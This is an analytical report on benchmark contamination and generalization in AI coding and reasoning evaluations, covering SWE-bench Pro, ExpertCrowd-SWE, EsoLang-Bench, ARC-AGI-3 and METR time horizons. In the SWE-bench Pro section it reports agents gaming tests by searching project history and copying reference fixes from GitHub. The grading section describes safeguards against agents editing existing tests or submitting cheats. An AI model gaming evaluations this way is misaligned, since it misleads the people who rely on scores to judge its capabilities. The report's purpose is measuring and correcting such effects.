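Muse Spark 1.1 leads on both sets, but the order of the other three models reverses. Their commercial scores each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so their true order is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score fell 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6's, just outside the margin of about 10 points for that comparison. If the private tasks are harder by the same amount for both models, the larger drop could mean that GPT-5.4 relied more on recall. But this difference is the largest among the six possible pairs of models, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

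Whether the gap has grown depends on how one measures it. The average drop rose from 6.1 points in the older group to 10.2 in the newer one, but the average share of their public score that models kept on the private code also rose, from 67% to 82%. The newer models also had a different harness, so neither trend is firm evidence about recall. Anyone who treats a shrinking gap as a warning would have to decide in advance whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio.

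Comparing scores from runs with different limits can make the gap look much larger than it is. Morph's table lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 9.1% on the commercial tasks and 42.7% on the public ones, a difference of 33.6 points, but the public score comes from runs with looser limits. According to Scale Labs, most models on the public leaderboard had up to 250 turns and no cap on cost. Under the tighter limits, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public tasks, so about 25 points of the difference are not due to private code.

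### Why private code may simply be harder

Scale Labs takes the drop as a sign that private code measures generalization more realistically. But models would also do worse if the startups' code were harder to work with, and company code may have little documentation or follow unwritten conventions. Scores also depend on which projects are chosen. Deng and colleagues found that all models solved less than 10% of the tasks in some public projects, while some models solved more than half in others. With only 11 projects in the public set, replacing a few could shift the average noticeably.

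Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the repaired public tasks, using three harnesses. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 0.3% for the harness. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The three models had fairly similar scores, so the choice of model would have mattered more with a wider range of models. Even so, changing the set of tasks can easily change a score by more than changing the model does.

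Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of Specific Labs' ten private tasks on average, compared with 99.1% of the repaired public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a raw gap of 60.3 points. Both results used Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The gap can't all be attributed to memory, because Specific Labs chose work, such as billing and tax calculations, that often involves several connected services. Ten tasks are also far too few for a precise average.

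### What matching would need

To isolate the effect of recall, researchers would have to pair public tasks with private ones of similar difficulty. They could start by matching programming language, project size, and the number of changed lines and files. The same people should write the requirements for both sets, and the same procedure should be used to check the tests. Agents should have the same budget on both sets and be unable to look up answers to either.

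Two tasks can match on all of this and still differ in difficulty, so the researchers would need a separate check. Zhang and colleagues used older models to check their new math problems, but this doesn't work well here because GPT-4o solved only 4.9% of the public tasks and 3.6% of the commercial ones, too few to show whether one set is harder. People could attempt samples from both sets instead, but some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days, and the testers would have to be equally unfamiliar with all the projects.

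Researchers can also estimate difficulty from the results of many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* does this for Datacurve's benchmark of the same name, using 36,289 results from 68 systems. In its statistical model, a system's chance of success depends mainly on its ability minus the task's difficulty. This helps compare tasks within a benchmark, but it can't separate difficulty from familiarity. If most of the systems have memorized a task, its estimated difficulty will be low.

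The 858 held-out tasks in SWE-bench Pro would allow a better comparison than the commercial ones. Like the public tasks, they come from copyleft projects and were prepared the same way, but Scale never released them. A model that does much better on the public tasks has probably benefited from their release, especially if models from before September 2025 do about equally well on both sets. The comparison would not show whether a model had memorized the projects' code, because that code is public for both sets. Deng and colleagues kept the held-out tasks for this kind of check, but Scale has not published any results from it.

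### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved a great deal in that time, but the two scores are not directly comparable.

GPT-5 scored 23.3% in the original announcement by Deng and colleagues, which used the tight limits. With looser limits, GPT-5 (high) scored 41.8% instead of 25.9%. The 80.3% must come from a different harness, because the top score on Scale's own leaderboard is still 61.5%, although that leaderboard lacks many of the newest models.

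The harness greatly affects some models' scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compares several models' scores with a simple command-line harness and with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. It reports that Codex raised GPT-5.4's score by about 4 points, from 50.5% to 54.7%, and GPT-5's by about 25 points.

Some agents also looked up the answers. Each task came with the project's saved history, which could include later versions of the code, and CAIS found that agents could search it for the official fix. They could also download the fixed code from the internet. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. After they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of them. The 114 it no longer solved make up 15.6% of the public set. In a separate repair effort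 that they cite, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

Looking up an answer raises an agent's score just as remembering it does. Lookup can also widen the gap between public and private tasks, because an agent can't download a startup's private code from GitHub. The raw gap may therefore reflect lookup as well as recall, unless the evaluator blocks the internet and removes the project's later history.

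### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI then checked whether the public tasks were fair. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

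OpenAI found tests that required unstated details, as in SWE-bench Verified, along with misleading instructions and weak tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

These results make the 80.3% look odd. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task but no broken ones would score only about 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken tasks. The top score has since risen to 93.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*. To reach that score, a model would have to pass more than three quarters of the broken tasks. Weak tests can explain only part of this. The models may also have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, remembered them or found them online. Models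 can therefore pass some broken tasks, and a high score on such a test can reflect a mix of skill, recall and lookup.

Dan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Many of the repairs affected only the grading software. When they changed a task's instructions to address a problem, they accepted the change only after a second engineer had solved the task from the new text alone. One task, for example, involves listing the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample" for an application whose folder is called "Sample.app", but the instructions did not mention removing the ending. All five systems in their comparison failed this task before the repair and solved it afterward.

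Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired version without access to the internet or the projects' later history. So faults in the test caused a large share of the earlier failures. Opus 5 may still have remembered some of the fixes.

Public scores are so close to 100% that any further change in the gap will come almost entirely from the private score. The repairs also covered only the public tasks, and the commercial tasks could well have the same flaws. Comparing the repaired set with the commercial one would mix differences in novelty and grading quality.

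In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. For a private test, this would mean giving independent auditors access, since outsiders can't otherwise examine the tasks.

### Writing tasks from scratch

OpenAI concluded that software developers should write tasks specifically to test models. Datacurve had taken this approach with DeepSWE, whose tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Agents work without internet access, and they can't find the solutions in the code's history because the solutions never became part of the projects. Epoch AI notes that all current models use the same harness and attempt the full set four times. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score dropped on altered versions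 of the tasks, which suggests that the originals have become less novel since their release.

ExpertCrowd-SWE is a newer set of 100 original tasks from Toptal, a network of freelance professionals. Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers write the tasks for codebases they already knew. The engineers could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, or any code from an employer or client. They could use AI to set up the software environment, but not to come up with the task or write the reference solution. Each task had to be hard because of the reasoning it required, not because information was missing.

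The 100 finished tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. The median instruction length is 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. 82 of the tasks start from a version of the code from August or September 2026. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

The agent works offline and can't see later versions of the project. The reference solution and grading software are in the same container as the agent (an isolated copy of the software environment), but in a folder the agent isn't permitted to open.

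### How ExpertCrowd-SWE grades a solution

Each task has its own grader, with a median of ten criteria. Most are automatic checks of what the program does, so different solutions can earn full credit. Every criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The author can also mark some criteria as "blockers", which a solution must meet to get a high score, and add "gates", which it must pass to get any score at all:

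- If the solution fails a gate, its score is 0.
- If it passes the gates but fails a blocker, its score is the weighted sum of the criteria or a fixed cap, whichever is lower.
- Otherwise, its score is the weighted sum.

A solution that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker that caps the score at 0.60 scores 0.60. If it also edits the project's existing tests to make them pass, and a gate forbids this, it scores 0.

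Vrdoljak and colleagues tested the graders before they tested any models. The reference solution had to score exactly 1, and both the unchanged project and a change that only added a comment had to score 0. They also checked that the grader accepted a different valid solution for 35 tasks, and that it rejected a deliberate cheat for 30, such as code that gives the right answer only for the inputs in the test. These checks should prevent much of the unfair grading found in SWE-bench, but 65 tasks had no alternative solution to check, so some graders may still be too strict.

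The team published 24 of the tasks and held out 76. The held-out tasks are not completely secret, because the team had to send them to the providers of the seven models it tested, which attempted nearly every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks, so the logs from its runs contain working solutions to almost half the benchmark.

### Four models that tie on one test and not on the other

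Four of the seven models were almost level on DeepSWE in early October 2026, with scores between 71.4% and 72.3%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, they are far apart:

| Model | Average score (%) | Attempts with full credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 3.0 |

On the newer test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 5 points lower than on DeepSWE, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 39 points lower. If DeepSWE had become familiar by then, one would expect a large drop like this from a model that depends heavily on recall. The result supports using scores on novel tasks, because the four models would have looked equally capable from their DeepSWE scores alone.

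Partial credit doesn't explain the difference. DeepSWE counts only complete successes, but when ExpertCrowd-SWE is scored that way, the four models are still 23.6 points apart.

Difficulty could explain much of it. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were hard for current models, and harder tasks can separate models that do equally well on easier ones. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, shows a similar effect. When Cognition replaced its benchmark with one that has larger tasks and stricter grading, the spread among six models' scores grew from 7.6 to 21.6 points. The new tasks may also have been less familiar, but Cognition did not design the update to test for that.

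Choosing tasks that models fail can also bias comparisons between models. The authors tried out their tasks on Claude Opus 5, and tasks that one model fails may be especially hard for closely related models. If so, the benchmark probably understates Claude Opus 5.5's lead.

The two tests also use different harnesses. DeepSWE gives every model the same simple command line, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model the kind of tools its provider supports, which may help some models more than others. DeepSWE counts a timeout as a failure, but Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any attempt that reached the limit on steps or output. This affected 55 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe the comparison with DeepSWE as "indicative rather than controlled".

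ExpertCrowd-SWE may allow a better comparison later. Its 24 public tasks and 76 held-out tasks follow the same rules and use the same kind of grader, so if later models gain much more on the public tasks, publication is the likely reason. Researchers could also use current models' scores to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two groups. With only 24 public tasks, though, the comparison would miss small effects, because the margin of error for a model like Claude Opus 5.5 would be about 11 points.

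Even the held-out tasks are only partly novel. Nobody has published the solutions, but nearly all the projects are public, and models have probably trained on much of their code. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a test of problem solving in "familiar-looking code".

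## What happens when the language or the rules are unfamiliar?

Most new coding tasks still use familiar languages and tools, so a model can draw on a lot of remembered knowledge. Another kind of test poses ordinary problems in an unfamiliar language or set of rules. If a model can add two numbers in Python but not in a language it has rarely seen, the failure comes from the unfamiliar language rather than the arithmetic.

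### Ordinary problems in strange languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short programming problems, such as reversing a line of text or finding the prime factors of a number. They asked models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which have almost no practical use:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of cells and change the number in the current cell.
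- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions.
- In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- A Shakespeare program looks like a play, and the characters' compliments and insults set the values of variables.

Each of the four difficulty levels has 20 problems. A program solves a problem only if it produces exactly the right output in all six tests. The models received full documentation for each language.

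In Python, GPT-5.4 xhigh (GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting) solved all 80 problems, while Kimi K2.5 solved 79. The best results that any of five models achieved in the other languages were far lower:

| Language | GitHub projects with its tag | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
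| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. The 11.2% came from a method that let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the test inputs, the correct outputs and its own mistakes.

This comparison matches familiar and novel tasks more closely than most, because the problems and tests are the same in every language. But changing the language affects both how familiar a task is and how hard it is.

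### Rare or just hard?

To show that the languages are rare, Sharma and Chopra point out that GitHub has about 340 times as many projects tagged Python as tagged Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as tagged Shakespeare. Developers also have little commercial reason to train models on these languages deliberately.

The languages are rare but not entirely novel. Brainfuck dates from 1993 and has only eight commands, so a model could learn a good deal about it from 2,028 projects.

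Rarity also poorly explains which languages the models did worst in. Befunge-98 has far fewer projects than Brainfuck, yet the best score in Befunge-98 was higher. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved anything in it. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with the better-represented languages and Whitespace with the scarcest, which contradicts their own counts.

Another explanation for the low scores is that the languages are hard to write. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and Sharma and Chopra call this the more important reason the benchmark is difficult. They still think difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. This argument isn't very convincing, because mathematics requires different skills from tracking a pointer through thousands of Brainfuck symbols, where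 one wrong symbol can ruin the program.

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that settling the question would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could invent small languages of equal complexity, train models on different amounts of each, and see how much the scores differ.

### Six agents with tools

In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues had six coding agents attempt the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter (the program that runs the code) was too slow.

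Each agent worked through the 80 problems for one language in a fixed order, in a single long session. It could write files and run programs without limit, and it kept its files from one problem to the next. For each problem, it could submit a solution up to three times to be checked against six hidden tests. After each submission it saw how many tests it had passed, but not the tests themselves. It couldn't return to earlier problems.

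| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Whitespace (%) | Shakespeare (%) | Befunge-98 (%) | Brainfuck (%) | Average of the four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
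| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The agents' scores span 88.4 points on the unfamiliar languages, compared with 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 xhigh beat Kimi K2.5 by only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which could easily be due to chance, but it solved almost nine times as many problems in the unfamiliar languages.

The 11.3% result reported for Kimi K2.5 may belong to an earlier model from the same company. The technical appendix lists the model's identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which is the earlier model's name. The other five agents' results still span 75 points.

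Chance can't explain differences this large. Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two between runs. The harness doesn't seem to explain them either. Claude ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi in the open-source OpenCode. But when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh repeated two of the languages in OpenCode, each solved only one or two fewer problems per language.

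Sharma and Chopra published the hidden tests with the benchmark, so newer models may have trained on them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 probably did not, because they came out before the tests were published.

### A harder familiar test gives nearly the same order

The wide spread doesn't prove that unfamiliarity causes the differences between the agents. Sharma and colleagues also compared them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks that use mainstream tools. Scores on that benchmark span 33.3 points, from 41.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 75.1% for GPT-5.4 xhigh.

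Terminal-Bench ranks the six agents in almost the same order as the unfamiliar languages do. GPT-5.4 xhigh is first and Opus 4.6 second on both. Only two pairs swap places: Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 mini, and Haiku 4.5 with Kimi K2.5. A safety team could therefore have learned much the same about which agents were ahead from a harder test of familiar skills. SWE-bench Verified may have hidden the gaps between agents mainly because they had nearly reached its ceiling.

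Agents with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently in unfamiliar languages. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini are less than a point apart on Terminal-Bench, but Sonnet solved about twice as many problems in the unfamiliar languages. With only six agents, it is hard to know how much weight to put on this.

### From 16 problems to 319

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 xhigh. Across the four languages, its best results without an agent's tools add up to 16 of 320 problems solved, while as an agent it solved 319.

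If the model's perfect Python score is used as the familiar score, the gap fell from 95 points to 0.3 without further training. The gap therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. Someone comparing an old model without tools to a new one with tools could easily mistake the effect of the tools for a more general model.

Tools helped Kimi K2.5 much less, raising its score from 3 problems to 36. Sharma and colleagues also limited how many times some agents could run code on each problem. Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose from three runs to unlimited, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom throughout, so the weaker agents needed more than extra runs.

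### How the strongest agents wrote Brainfuck

The fourth Brainfuck problem is to add two whole numbers, which is surprisingly awkward. The program receives each digit as a character code, so a "5" arrives as 53. A cell can't hold a number above 255, so the sum of 100 and 200 doesn't fit in one cell. Some of the numbers are also negative.

Opus 4.6 had written the first three programs by hand, and the longest was only 115 bytes. Its handwritten program for the addition problem was 1,884 bytes long and failed. It then changed its approach:

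1. It wrote a Python library that gives each digit its own Brainfuck cell and keeps track of which cell the program is pointing to.
2. The library has functions for small jobs, such as moving to a cell or copying a number, and each function outputs the Brainfuck symbols for its job. To move from cell 3 to cell 10, for example, it outputs seven `>` symbols.
3. Opus 4.6 wrote the addition program by combining these functions. Running the Python code produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.
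4. It kept the library and used it again for multiplication and later problems.

When a generated program failed, successful agents fixed the Python code and regenerated the program instead of editing the Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. Their instructions didn't suggest it, yet GPT-5.4 xhigh built a very similar library. In Whitespace, Opus 4.6 wrote its generator before attempting the first problem.

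The agents had turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. They still had to work out what the Brainfuck should do, but they could do most of this in Python, which they know extremely well. Programmers have long written tools that generate Brainfuck, so the idea isn't new. High scores here therefore show that an agent can use familiar skills in an unfamiliar setting, but not that it can manage without those skills.

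This approach may also explain part of the 88.4-point spread in scores. An agent that builds a good library on the fourth problem can reuse it on the next 76, while an agent without one has to struggle with each problem.

### When generators were forbidden

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by making the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98.

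The restriction may exaggerate the effect a little, because Sharma and colleagues enforced it by removing the agents' command line, which is also useful for other things, such as writing scripts to test a program. Even without it, both agents solved more than twice as many Brainfuck problems as Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 with generators allowed, so they were better at writing Brainfuck directly as well as at using generators to avoid it.

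The generator also worked in languages other than Python. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

### Advice and helper code

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents just hadn't thought of using a generator. They turned Opus 4.6's methods into written advice to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers one digit at a time and test unusual inputs. In another version, the agents also received general-purpose helper code from the strongest agents' sessions, with no solutions to the problems.

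| Agent | Language | Problems solved alone | With advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made little difference. With the helper code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 on Brainfuck and beat Opus's score of 64 on Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently could use a generator but couldn't build a good one, while Haiku 4.5 couldn't do much even with the helper code.

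The Befunge-98 results are harder to interpret because it isn't clear why GPT-5.4 mini benefited so much from the helper code. The code was a small simulator for checking programs, but the agents could already run their programs in an interpreter.

The Brainfuck results suggest that a safety team could underestimate a model by relying on its low score on novel tasks. GPT-5.4 mini solved only 5 problems alone, but someone with access to a stronger agent's code could raise the number to 53 without retraining the model.

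### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules the player must discover. It was made by the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or everyday symbols, so knowing that green usually means "go" doesn't help.

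*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. The score compares how many moves the player makes with how many people needed. An agent that wins with many extra moves therefore gets less credit, and a score of 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of the games. Reasoning and tool use don't count as moves, so an agent can think for as long as its budget allows.

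The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. For instance, two games that each need a 100-line program would be too similar if a single 90-line program could solve both. This check can't show whether a developer has trained a model on similar games of its own.

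### From under 1% to 100%

Models went from almost no success to near-perfect scores in about six months, but only with certain harnesses:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Simpler setup (%) | Fuller setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 30 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

For Opus 5, the fuller setup was AVO, an agent system built by NVIDIA (2026). Both Astra models used what ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls a provider adapter. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter also saves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, though NVIDIA's system had done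 so with Opus 5 in August. The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score depended heavily on an adapter that helps the model remember what it has worked out. At medium reasoning effort, the model scored 38.6% with the standard setup and 98.4% with the adapter. Raising the effort to its maximum increased the standard score to only 62.7%. But *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness with the result, because the adapter doesn't supply the rules of the games.

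The earlier low scores had been misleading for the same reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how surprised the company was that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Saving its reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, the model solved all six levels.

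A safety team that used the official score to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol handled new situations would have badly underestimated the model. The fuller setup is probably the better guide for judging danger, because OpenAI's customers can turn on the same two settings.

### What GPT-6 Astra did in the games

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it described the games with compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction a central part was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms. The best agents working in Brainfuck also replaced something awkward with a description that was easier to work with.

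In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is impressed by these symbolic models but argues that the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are harder to check than in a game. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether he is right, because its games are short and have a definite end.

The ability is also no longer limited to the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model and a single graphics processor. Its agents test a guess about the rules by trying a few moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in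 files.

### When the format becomes familiar

In the ARC Prize Foundation's two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the player sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The official test puzzles are private, and each has its own rule. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI from 2019 to 2024.

But the format was public, and a computer can easily check the answers. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The training puzzles would then cover so much of the possible range that a private puzzle would no longer be very new to the model.

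The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received the puzzles as grids of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which color each number represented, but Gemini used the correct colors in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. It had clearly learned the format, though this doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

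ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for less time than its predecessor. The winning contest score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to stay difficult for longer, but some of its games are public too, and developers can build more like them. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores could therefore reflect better learning during play, practice on similar games, better harnesses or a mixture of these. Comparing a model's scores on these games with its scores on games of a very different design would help distinguish the effects of practice from general skill.

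Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems to EsoLang-Bench every six months, starting in November 2026. New problems in the same languages would probably do little to challenge an agent like GPT-5.4 xhigh, which has already shown it can build the tools it needs. Sharma and colleagues suggest inventing a new language. Agents would have no remembered code in that language, but they could still write a Python program that generates it.

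## Does familiarity explain success on long agent tasks?

Short games and puzzles in unfamiliar languages differ greatly from the unsupervised work that worries safety teams. METR, a nonprofit research group that measures how well AI models work on their own, uses longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The seven-month doubling in task length that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from its results. If models succeed mainly because these tasks or similar ones were in their training data, the trend is a poorer guide to dangerous autonomy than it appears.

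### From success rates to a time horizon

METR compares how often a model completes a task with how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 in January 2026. They come from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Time a person needs | Tasks with public statements and solutions |
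|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 |
| HCAST (mostly software work) | 157 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | 28 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 5 | 8 hours or more | 5 |

For the human time, METR uses the geometric mean of successful attempts, so if one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

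p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Each model has its own time horizon, h, and its own β, which determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. In a family of four, each task counts half as much as a task on its own.

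Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.5. The formula then simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + √(t/8)), with t in hours. The model's chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task, 67% on a 2-hour task and 33% on a 32-hour task. So a model with an 8-hour horizon can still fail one in five tasks that take a person half an hour.

METR (2026) warns that a time horizon measures how much human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

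### Leaving out the public tasks

In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10%, rising for some models and falling for others. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model METR had tested. Its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 40%.

At first sight, this looks like a large familiar-novel gap in a leading model. METR traced it to a handful of tasks by comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass:

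| Public task | Collection | Opus 4.5 success (%) | Opus 4.6 success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `which_does_worse` | HCAST | 0 | 0 |
| `symbolic_regression/level_2` | HCAST | 0 | 83 |
| `nanogpt_chat_rl` | RE-Bench | 0 | 100 |
| `rust_codecontests_inference` | RE-Bench | 25 | 100 |
| `small_scaling_law` | RE-Bench | 25 | 86 |
| `fix_embedding` | RE-Bench | 50 | 100 |

The RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of the difference. They are optimization tasks, in which an agent tries to improve a measured result, such as a program's speed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also does especially well on other optimization tasks. METR therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

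This explanation is plausible. All the RE-Bench tasks are public, but they are also all long optimization tasks, so removing them changes the kind of work in the test as well as how familiar it is. It also removes five of the only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, which matter most for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation. A developer that had trained a model on many similar tasks could still truthfully say it had not trained on the task itself, and Spiesberger and colleagues found with MuSR that similar training tasks can raise scores a lot. A better check would be to test Opus 4.6 on new, private optimization tasks of the same length. If it did just as well on those, there would be little reason to suspect that it had recalled the public ones.

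### Why several hours may mean little

Horizons near the top of METR's range are very uncertain. The margins of error often extend to about half or twice the estimate, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the test. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The formula can also give a shorter horizon for better results. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Correcting for errors in the human times would also lower the horizon. One rough correction reduced the private-only figure to 5 hours 20 minutes.

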